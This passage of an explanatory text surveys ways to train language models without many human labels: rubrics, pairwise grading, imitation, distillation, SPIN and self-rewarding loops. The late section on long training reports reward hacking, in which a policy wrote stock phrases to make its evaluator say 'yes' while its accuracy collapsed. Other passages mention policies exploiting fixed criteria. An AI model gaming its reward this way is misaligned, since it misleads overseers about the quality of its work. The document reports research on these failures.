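Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Their main baseline was direct scoring, in which the judge marks each response out of 10 without a rubric. Rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31 per cent relative to direct scoring, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7 per cent. Giving one mark for the whole rubric worked better than adding up weighted marks for each criterion. A fixed list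 of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Score out of 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
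| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without a reference answer improved on direct scoring by 8 points, but showing the judge a reference answer and no rubric did almost as well. Using both gave the best result. Human-written rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer, so experts' time may be better spent writing or approving the reference answer.

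HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to satisfy checklists as GPT-4o-mini interprets them. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem, but it measures scientific knowledge and is weak evidence of how well the model gives advice.

In another test, changing the details of the rubric had only a modest effect. The score was 37.2 per cent with all criteria and weights, the same without pitfalls, and 38.8 per cent without the importance labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 per cent. Which model wrote the rubrics also made only a modest difference when there was no reference answer, with scores from 31.1 to 34.2 per cent across six models.

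Rubrics helped small judges most, which makes grading cheaper. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies using judges of different sizes, and the policies scored between 25.0 and 27.9 per cent with rubrics and between 22.0 and 25.4 per cent without them.

### Grading responses side by side

Two letters to the estranged brother may both mention the funeral and avoid blame. If those are the criteria, both get full marks, even if most readers would clearly prefer one. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a basic weakness of grading one response at a time. The judge also has to apply the same absolute standard in thousands of separate readings, and a fixed list of criteria gives the policy a stable target to exploit.

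A system developed at Alibaba writes new criteria for each pair of responses. Its judge first lists the differences between the two, for instance that one letter opens with a memory and the other with an apology. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences and scores each one from −2 to 2, depending on which response is better and by how much. The weighted average of these scores is the preference score. Programs separately check requirements such as a word limit, and the system adds their results to the reward.

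The judge writes its criteria by following a general document, the meta-rubric, which also specifies which failures are unacceptable. Jia and colleagues refined the meta-rubric by having a model propose edits and keeping the versions that best predicted about 2,000 human choices. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7 per cent without training the judge, a large gain from labels that would cost about $2,000 to $20,000 at $1 to $10 each.

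The system picks one response at random from a group of 16 and compares the other 15 with it. This takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The Open Rubric System averaged 89.4 per cent across four reward-model benchmarks. A version that graded responses one at a time averaged 86.1 per cent, and the best ordinary reward model in the comparison averaged 84.3 per cent. The system's advantage over one-at-a-time grading was largest, at 6 points, on a set of Chinese-language preferences covering more than 40 kinds of request. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the system averaged 82.6 per cent, 5 points more than a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million preference pairs.

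Jia and colleagues also trained the same policy with three different rewards:

| Benchmark | Ordinary reward model | Rubric, one response at a time | Rubric, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
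| Chinese Simple QA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Almost three quarters of the improvement over the ordinary reward model came from JudgeMark-v2. The score on EQ-Bench, probably the closest of the five benchmarks to advice about an estranged brother, fell by a point. These results support the claim that side-by-side grading separates responses better. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, which none of the five benchmarks measures directly.

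*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) deals with fixed targets differently, by comparing pairs of responses during training to add new criteria. It starts from human-written rubrics, which average 10.4 criteria for everyday prompts and 18.0 for expert ones. Dynalize's penalties follow the same idea but correct a reward model.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

A developer who already has preference labels can learn the criteria from them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Rubric-ARM. It trains two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write a rubric for each prompt and one to choose between two responses using that rubric.

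Both models first learn to imitate example rubrics and judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains them alternately. The judge receives a reward when its choice matches the preference label. The rubric writer receives one when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice, so it learns to write criteria that predict preferences. Training the judge first matters because a poor judge's choices are an unreliable guide to which rubrics are useful. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8 to 72.4 per cent.

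One test prompt is a question about whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM generated a strict rule that the response must discuss thumb wars, and its judge correctly rejected a response about armed conflict. Another judge, trained without rubrics, chose that response.

| Judge | Average accuracy on reward-model tests |
|---|---|
| The same base model, prompted to write and use rubrics | 58.9% |
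| Rubric-RM, trained only by imitation | 70.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8% |
| Rubric-ARM, majority of five votes | 76.2% |

The method is also fast. It judged 100 prompts in 33.5 seconds, while three judges of similar size that write out long chains of reasoning took 171 to 260 seconds.

GRPO training with Rubric-ARM also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 36.2 to 44.8 per cent. Training with RM-R1, a reasoning judge that does not use rubrics, raised it to 42.7 per cent.

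Rubric-ARM still needs comparisons, because every reward in its training depends on a preference label. A language model can supply the labels, but a developer who wants the criteria to reflect people's choices still has to pay people to compare responses. The advantage over an ordinary reward model is that the developer can read the criteria and find out why a response won.

### What a rubric costs

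Writing criteria, or rubrics, has become a large part of the human work behind AI. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 carried in Chinese, reports that AI companies have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics. Of the more than 30 workers Dzieza interviewed, some write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some use finished rubrics to grade responses.

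The former marketing writer's tasks took hours because each also required a prompt and an ideal response. Some developers want rubrics only for prompts that their model fails on, and finding those takes even longer. One retail expert's target time for this work was cut from eight hours per task to three and a half. She admitted asking chatbots for help, which the platforms forbid. A developer that pays for human expertise may therefore receive some AI-written work. Turnover is also high. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

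A simple rubric takes much less time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes per rubric. At $100 an hour, each rubric costs $29.50.

A rubric saves money if it replaces more comparisons than the same money would buy. That break-even number is the cost of the rubric divided by the cost of one comparison, or the ratio of the times they take if the same expert could do either job at the same wage. Reading a prompt and two 500-word responses takes about 4.3 minutes, so a 17.7-minute rubric costs as much as about four comparisons. The table also includes a three-hour task at $86 an hour, the average rate that Mercor advertises, according to Fortune (2026).

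| Expert's task | Cost | Break-even at $1 per comparison | Break-even at $10 per comparison | Break-even if the same expert compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only, 17.7 minutes | $29.50 | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt, ideal response and rubric, 3 hours | $258 | 258 | 26 | 42 |

These figures leave out the supplier's share and the time an expert spends thinking about a comparison after reading it. A rubric quickly pays for itself if the alternative is to have people judge every new response. GRPO samples 16 responses each time it returns to a prompt, and comparing 15 of them with the remaining one would take 15 human judgements. If each judgement costs $1, the clinician's rubric pays for itself on the second visit to the prompt.

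However, few developers would buy those judgements when a reward model could score the new responses instead. For $100,000, a developer can buy 100,000 comparisons at $1 each or about 3,400 clinician rubrics. A reward model trained on the comparisons works on prompts that nobody has labelled, whereas each rubric covers only one prompt. For general conversation, the comparisons are probably the better purchase. Rubrics make more sense in a specialised field, where comparisons also need experts and a few thousand well-chosen prompts may be enough. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment used about 3,500 prompts.

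Language models can write rubrics cheaply. In the clinical study, a model wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or 2 cents each, and they ranked the systems about as consistently as the clinicians' rubrics did. But the most effective synthetic rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* depended on reference answers, and careful projects also pay experts to check the criteria. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, a model drafted the criteria, an expert rewrote and weighted them, and at least one more expert reviewed the result. Senior experts then spot-checked about 30 per cent of the tasks.

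Grading costs money too, though much less. One pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each produces 320,000 responses. At the 0.03 to 0.06 cents per vote in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, one vote per response would cost about $100 to $200, and checking 7.5 criteria separately would cost about $700 to $1,400.

### Can taste be written down?

A developer could require that the letter to the brother mention the funeral, assign no blame and ask for nothing. A wooden letter can meet all three criteria, and a better one might fail the third by asking after the brother's children. People often recognise good writing without being able to explain beforehand what makes it good, so they may be able to choose the better of two letters even when they can't write a rubric that would identify it.

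AI companies are spending money on the assumption that much of taste can be explained. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, and its chief executive discusses why laboratories need rubrics more than raw text in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Dzieza found an advertisement seeking experts in North American teenage humour who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. These examples show demand for written explanations of taste, but not that training on them makes models write better.

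Some direct evidence suggests that rubrics can capture quality in writing. In *R2-Write* (2026), AI judges used rubrics to score 50 pieces of creative writing and 50 reports. Three human experts reviewed the judges' scores and reasons and agreed with about 90 per cent of them. However, the experts saw each score before giving their opinion, which made agreement easier than if they had scored the writing independently.

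*iRULER* (2026) reports a stricter test, on essays. When a language model scored essays using a rubric, its total scores agreed with experts' at 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.76 without a rubric. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, at 0.73 for language use and only 0.53 for content, although the experts agreed fairly well with each other about content. A model with a rubric can therefore produce a sensible total even when it applies some of the criteria poorly.

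Results on literary preference are weaker. On WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts that includes poetry, promotional writing and non-fiction, Rubric-ARM chose the preferred text 63.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. That was the best result among the judges tested. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among readers, which no rubric could resolve. On a creative-writing benchmark, policies trained with Rubric-ARM scored 39.3 and those trained with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method scored 38.8, so learning the criteria from preferences made little difference to the writing.

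Side-by-side grading partly answers the objection, because the criteria don't have to cover every virtue of a letter in advance. The judge can compare two letters and add sincerity to the criteria if one sounds more sincere. But the judge is a language model, and its biases affect which letter it rates as more sincere. The fall in the EQ-Bench score suggests that more detailed criteria don't necessarily improve this kind of judgement.

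Written criteria make decisions about taste visible. If readers disagree about how long a letter should be, a rubric that rewards brevity makes the choice explicit, and anyone who disagrees can propose a change. A reward model trained on the same readers' choices may favour one side for reasons that nobody can inspect. *Rubrics as Rewards* and Xu and colleagues both used language models to evaluate open-ended writing, so neither study shows whether people prefer writing from policies trained on rubrics or from policies trained on human choices.

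## Demonstrations and self-generated signals

The best rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments came from reference answers. A developer who has good answers could skip the grading and train the policy to imitate them, but this gave the lowest HealthBench score in those experiments. Imitation works better when a strong language model writes the answers. Other methods have the policy produce part of its own training signal. All of them reduce the number of human labels a developer must buy, though most still rely on human judgements collected earlier.

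### What imitation leaves out

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here *y_t* is the *t*-th token of the example, and *y_{<t}* are the tokens before it. The 40-token letter in the DPO example had a log-probability of −50 under the reference model, so its loss is 50, or 1.25 per token.

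The loss depends only on the demonstrated letter. Making that letter more likely must make other responses less likely, since probabilities add up to 1, but the loss doesn't determine which ones. After training on the letter, a model may write more letters of every kind, including ones that blame the brother for the silence. A preference pair with a blaming letter as the rejected response would teach the model to avoid blaming him. Imitation also gives every token the same weight, so a comma counts as much as the word that turns a regret into an accusation.

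The skill of the writer matters too. If a labeller writes a wooden letter, the model learns to write wooden letters.

### A thousand good examples

The best-known case for imitation is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces from a Reddit fiction forum and 50 items from a dataset of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 responses themselves.

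Crowdworkers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 65 per cent of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF. The figure was 58 per cent against Google's Bard, 46 per cent against Claude and 43 per cent against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its initial training on web text, and later training mainly teaches it which style to use with users. If so, a small set of good, varied examples should be enough. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the examples for quality raised the model's average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same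 kind improved the grade little.

The comparison with DaVinci003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because LIMA and DaVinci003 had different initial training. All four figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4 beat LIMA outright 57 per cent of the time. LIMA, which had only 13 safety examples in its training data, responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

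LIMA also used human judgements that its count of 1,000 examples doesn't include. Zhou and colleagues kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10, so the 400 answers represent at least 4,000 votes from readers, which are preference judgements that the developer got for free. Writing examples from scratch costs much more. If each response took an hour at $50, the 200 that the researchers wrote would cost $10,000, and a full set of 1,000 would cost $50,000.

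Win rates may also overstate the quality of a model trained this way. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems. GPT-4o preferred the first model's responses to maths questions, although many of them gave wrong answers. A judge that rewards style over correctness in maths may do the same with advice, where errors are harder to spot.

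### What human comparisons added to InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a better test because the model trained only on demonstrations and the RLHF model started from the same GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the RLHF model 73.4 ± 2 per cent of the time. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, raters also preferred RLHF to supervised fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin after adjustment for response length.

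However, InstructGPT's RLHF model was trained on about 33,000 rankings as well as the demonstrations. The result shows that the rankings helped, but not that they were a better use of money than more demonstrations. If a demonstration takes half an hour and labour costs $50 an hour, each one costs $25, the same as 25 comparisons at $1 or two and a half at $10. Nobody has published a test on open-ended tasks that spends the same amount on each. LIMA's results suggest that the first thousand demonstrations help far more than the next ten thousand, which would favour switching to comparisons fairly early.

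### Imitating a stronger model

The balance changes when a language model writes the demonstrations. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked whether a strong model is more useful as a teacher, whose responses the policy imitates, or as a judge.

Many successful AI-feedback recipes used two models of different strength. GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, and the stronger GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs. An improvement after preference training could therefore come from the use of preference labels or simply from learning from a stronger model for the first time.

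To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the AI-feedback version, each model imitated GPT-3.5 on 10 per cent of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest, using DPO. For most models, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts, with no preference training, did as well or better for every model. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave the same pattern. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, preference training added almost nothing.

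Their explanation is that preference training can only choose among the responses in its data. They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, ranked by quality. The teacher's actions centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. After imitating 500,000 of the teacher's actions, the student performed about as well as the teacher. When it instead learned from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own actions, it improved but stayed well below the teacher, because its samples contained almost no high-quality actions. The simulation exaggerates the problem, because in the experiments with language models one response in each pair came from the teacher.

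The win rate depended more on the starting model than on which model wrote the responses in the comparison pairs. Mistral 7B reached 71.1 per cent with pairs built from its own responses and 68.5 per cent with pairs from the weaker Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0 per cent with its own pairs and 47.6 per cent with Mistral's.

One reason to discount the results slightly is that when GPT-4 or Claude was the teacher, it also judged the benchmark, and judges tend to favour text from their own model family. A student that imitates GPT-4 may benefit from this bias more than one that only learns from GPT-4's choices. The bias could make a tie look like a small win for imitation, but it probably can't explain why preference training added so little when GPT-4 was both teacher and judge.

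Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people can compare responses more easily than they can write them, while the reverse is true of language models. A person can read a prompt and two 500-word letters in about four minutes but may need an hour to write one. At 2023 prices, GPT-4 cost about 4 cents to write such a letter and about 8 cents to compare two in both orders. People may also write shorter and less careful responses than the ones they prefer to read. Human comparisons therefore add information that human demonstrations lack, while a strong model's demonstrations already contain most of the information in its comparisons.

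### Who paid for the teacher

Training a model on a stronger model's output, called distillation, is very cheap for the weaker model's developer. At 4 cents per response, 10,000 demonstrations from GPT-4 cost $400, and the first few thousand probably provide most of the benefit.

A student model trained on the outputs of GPT-4 or Claude copies behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to shape. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and Anthropic trained Claude with AI feedback on top of human helpfulness labels. Meta collected more than a million human annotations for Llama 2, which would cost at least $1 million at $1 each. A developer who distils Llama 2's chat model gets some of the benefit of those annotations without paying for them.

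Distillation can replace RLHF for a developer who doesn't need to surpass existing models. It can't replace RLHF for the developer of the strongest model, who has no better teacher model to copy, or for a team whose users want something that existing models do badly. The student model also inherits the teacher's faults, including any tendency to give long answers.

Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 results also suggest that text from a strong model is good value on a small budget, although they combined imitation with DPO and their human data was old. Imitation may have done worse than reward-based training in Gunjal and colleagues' work because the rewards scored the policy's own responses, so that training could correct mistakes the policy actually made.

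### Rewards from another model's token probabilities

Distillation can also work through reinforcement learning, where the teacher scores the student's responses without writing any of its own. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model, the verifier, that produces no verdict at all. It reads the policy's response, and the reward for each token is the log-probability the verifier gives it:

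$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π_φ (phi) is the verifier. A token to which it assigns a 50 per cent probability scores −0.69, and one at 1 per cent scores −4.6. The policy samples several responses, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring tokens more likely. If the policy and the verifier split text into tokens differently, the method matches the tokens by their position in the text.

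A short derivation shows what this reward does. For whole responses, the average reward equals:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi\big) - H(\pi)$$

*H*(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The policy raises its reward by becoming more like the verifier (distillation) and by becoming less varied. At the extreme, it would give every user the verifier's most predictable response. For the letter to the brother, that response might open with "I hope you're doing well".

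Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, discarding its preference labels. The verifier was a small instruction-tuned Gemma model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results on 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives the average across the two judges, with ties counted as half a win.

| Starting model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against a conventionally trained version |
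|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, web text only | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web text only | 55.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, web text only | 61.2% | 9.2% |
| OLMo-2 1B, after SFT | 61.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% | – |

Gorbett and Shirazi's method had a win rate of 44 per cent against the conventionally trained version of OLMo-2, which had gone through DPO from the same starting point. They say that their method matches it, but with 805 prompts chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The two were closer when the judges compared each with a third model, against which the new method won 36.2 per cent of the time and DPO 37.6 per cent.

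Part of the improvement does not depend on the verifier's knowledge. A verifier with random weights still gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a win rate of 55.8 per cent against its starting point. Every real verifier did better, with the best reaching 70.0 per cent in that experiment, and larger verifiers generally helped more.

The method needs only prompts and no new human labels. But Google had already trained the verifier to follow instructions, so its probabilities reflect earlier human and AI feedback. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse into uniform responses, but they didn't test long training runs, where collapse would be most likely.

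### SPIN: the model's own answers as the rejected ones

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) starts from a set of demonstrations and adds examples of what to avoid, which imitation lacks. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the fine-tuned model answer each prompt in its own training set. The dataset's response becomes the chosen one and the model's response the rejected one. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, notes that the loss is then identical to DPO's.

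The model from the previous round, π_t, writes the rejected responses and serves as the reference model. After each round, the newly trained model replaces it in both roles.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's response says it has no current data and mentions buses. The fine-tuned model instead gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which are probably invented. After one round of SPIN, it describes the options without percentages. The model had not learned from imitation that invented figures were a mistake, because no example contained them.

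The SPIN experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and maths rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, and its MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 out of 10. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset improved the test average by less than 1 per cent. After two rounds, the SPIN model also did better on those tests than a model trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

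The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and the last two together about 1. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts such a plateau. Under ideal conditions, each round changes the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

*p*_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset, and λ plays the same role as β in DPO. Suppose the dataset's writers answer the brother prompt with a letter 80 per cent of the time and with tips 20 per cent of the time, while the model initially gives each half the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of letters rises to 67 per cent after one round and 74 per cent after two. It approaches 80 per cent but never exceeds it, even if every reader would prefer a letter.

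SPIN needs a good response to every prompt but no preference labels. Paying people to write 50,000 responses at $25 each would cost $1.25 million, while 50,000 comparisons at $1 each would cost $50,000. Chen and colleagues took their target responses from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, although they describe the data as human. Their experiment is therefore closer to distillation from a stronger model than to learning from people.

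SPIN also treats the model's response as the worse one even when it is better. This does little harm early in training, when the dataset's responses are clearly better. If the model later writes a better response than the one in the dataset, training pushes it back towards the dataset's version.

### Self-rewarding: the model judges its own answers

In a self-rewarding loop, the model also judges the responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on two sets of examples. The first contained 3,200 human-written responses that volunteers had ranked highest in the Open Assistant dataset. The second contained 1,630 model-written judgements, each of which assessed a response and scored it out of five. Yuan and colleagues kept only judgements whose scores put the responses in the same order as human rankings did.

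The loop then ran without further human labels. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and DPO trained the model on these pairs. The improved model then produced the next set of pairs.

| Model | Training data added | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings |
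|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,200 responses | – | – | 65.1% |
| Round 1 | 1,630 judging examples | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Round 2 | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Round 3 | 6,942 self-labelled pairs | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The last column shows how often the model ordered two responses as people had. Training the model on human-filtered judging examples raised this rate by 13.6 points, and two rounds of training on its own output added only 3 more, so most of the improvement came from people's rankings.

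The final model also beat Llama 2 70B Chat, which scored 13.87 per cent after Meta trained the same base model on its million annotations. This comparison may overstate the saving in annotations, because the responses more than doubled in length between rounds 1 and 3 and the win rates are not corrected for length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues themselves preferred the later models by growing margins, which supports the trend but has the same problem with length.

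Self-training helped least in maths and reasoning, which suggests that the model learned to use its existing knowledge better but gained little new knowledge. Self-training also required preference pairs, since performance didn't improve when Yuan and colleagues added only the model's best responses as examples to imitate.

Some human input entered indirectly through Llama 2 70B Chat, which wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, which helped choose when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues showed that the model could write its own prompts instead. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that later work also had the model judge its own judgements to improve its agreement with people.

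### Why the loop can be stable

A model that trains on its own judgements might be expected to drift or collapse. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that under certain conditions it becomes steadily more consistent. Their version of the loop has no written judgements. The reward is the log-probability that the current policy gives to its own response:

$$r_t(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

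If we put this reward into the formula for the ideal RLHF policy with β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the model answers the brother prompt with a bland template 50 per cent of the time, a good letter 30 per cent and a list of tips 20 per cent. The template's share rises to 66 per cent after one round, 87 after two and 98 after three, by which point the good letter's share has fallen to less than 2 per cent.

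Fu and colleagues measure the starting model's lack of confidence with a quantity κ₀ (kappa), the average of 1 divided by the probability of its likeliest response. It is 2 if that probability is always a half and 1,000 if it is always one in a thousand. They prove that a single round can fail often when κ₀ is large compared with the number of training pairs, *n*. After *T* rounds, the chance that the model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of:

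$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + s^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sqrt{nc}}}$$

Because *s* is less than 1, the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a weak start soon stops mattering. What remains falls in proportion to 1/√*n*.

The proof needs three main assumptions. The network must be able to represent the ideal policy. It must give its top response a probability of at least some minimum *c* for every prompt in every round. The top response must also always lead the runner-up by a margin γ in log-probability.

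The minimum *c* is a serious problem for long responses. If no token in a 400-token letter has more than a 90 per cent chance, the most likely letter has a probability of at most 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Even with γ and δ close to 1, the bound is not useful until *n* exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs. The theorem is therefore much more useful for short answers than for advice or fiction.

It also guarantees only that the model becomes confident in its own top response, not that people would like that response. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit an external preference. Their result helps explain why a self-rewarding loop can stabilize instead of collapsing. But the human-filtered judging examples in Yuan and colleagues' experiments are a more likely explanation of why the loop settled on better responses.

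### Long training and reward hacking

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested what happens when such training runs for a long time. In its method, RLME, an evaluator reads the response and a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability the evaluator gives to "Yes". The evaluator can be the policy itself.

The experiment used school maths problems, whose answers could be checked without being shown to the model. Qwen3-4B-Base started at about 30 per cent accuracy. Training on its own evaluations of its answers raised that above 90 per cent, nearly the same as an otherwise identical run that rewarded correct answers directly. The choice of evaluator mattered less than the choice of model to train.

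With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write whatever made the evaluator output "yes", such as repeating its final answer or stating that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". An ensemble of four evaluators from different developers made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the same tricks worked on most of them.

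Rentschler and Roberts prevented it with a little ground truth, by giving the evaluator the correct answer in some prompts before asking its question. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10 per cent of prompts, and declined only slightly with 1 per cent.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, saw a related failure in a system that also writes its own questions. One model wrote factual questions, answered them with a search tool and judged the answers. It earned a reward for questions on which the judge's verdicts were split, since those should be neither too easy nor too hard. When the judge was left untrained, the questions became so difficult by the third cycle that the verdicts were close to random. Random verdicts are also split, so the reward stayed high while the answers stopped improving. Training the judge as well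 delayed the problem, and adding real verification data equal to 1 per cent of another system's training set raised the final accuracy further.

Both studies had answer keys. In an open-ended domain, the nearest equivalent would be human judgements on a small share of the responses. Judging 1 per cent of the responses in a run of 100,000 would take 1,000 judgements and cost $1,000 to $10,000. Nobody has shown that this works as well, and it may not. A single human label is wrong or reflects only personal taste perhaps one time in six, whereas a maths answer is certain. It is also unclear what to give an evaluator of letters, where an evaluator of maths would get the correct number. A human-written letter is one option, but a good response may look nothing like it.

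Rentschler and Roberts tried one task with less clear-cut goals, staying faithful to a supplied text even when it contradicts common knowledge. When they added a question about faithfulness to the reward for correct answers, the score on a separate faithfulness test rose from 61.8 to 70.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the original reading tasks fell from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent. The model could improve without faithfulness labels, but someone had to think of the question and accept the loss in accuracy.

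### Can a model learn preferences it doesn't already hold?

The main objection to self-generated signals is that they contain no new information about people. If a model gives high ratings to something readers dislike, training on its own ratings cannot correct the mistake and will only make the model repeat it more consistently.

Defenders of self-judgement reply that a model may recognise a good letter even though it seldom writes one. Its initial training included many letters, advice columns and arguments about both, so it may have learned much about what people like without applying it. Training the model on its own judgements could then teach it to use this knowledge when it writes.

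A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a model writes a good letter 30 per cent of the time and generates four letters for each training pair. At least one of the four will be good 76 per cent of the time, so a perfect judge would select a good letter that often, and training would help a lot. A judge that chose at random would select a good letter only 30 per cent of the time, and training would not help. If the judge consistently preferred bad letters, perhaps because they were longer, it would select a good one less than 1 per cent of the time, and training would make the model worse.

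The evidence that judging is easier than generating comes mostly from tasks unlike letter-writing. RLME's jump from 30 to over 90 per cent was in maths, where a model can check an answer by working through the problem again. A model can't check in this way whether a letter will move an estranged brother. Swamy and colleagues did find that judging summaries was easier than writing them, but their judge had learned from human comparisons. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were often better at generating answers than at telling good ones from bad.

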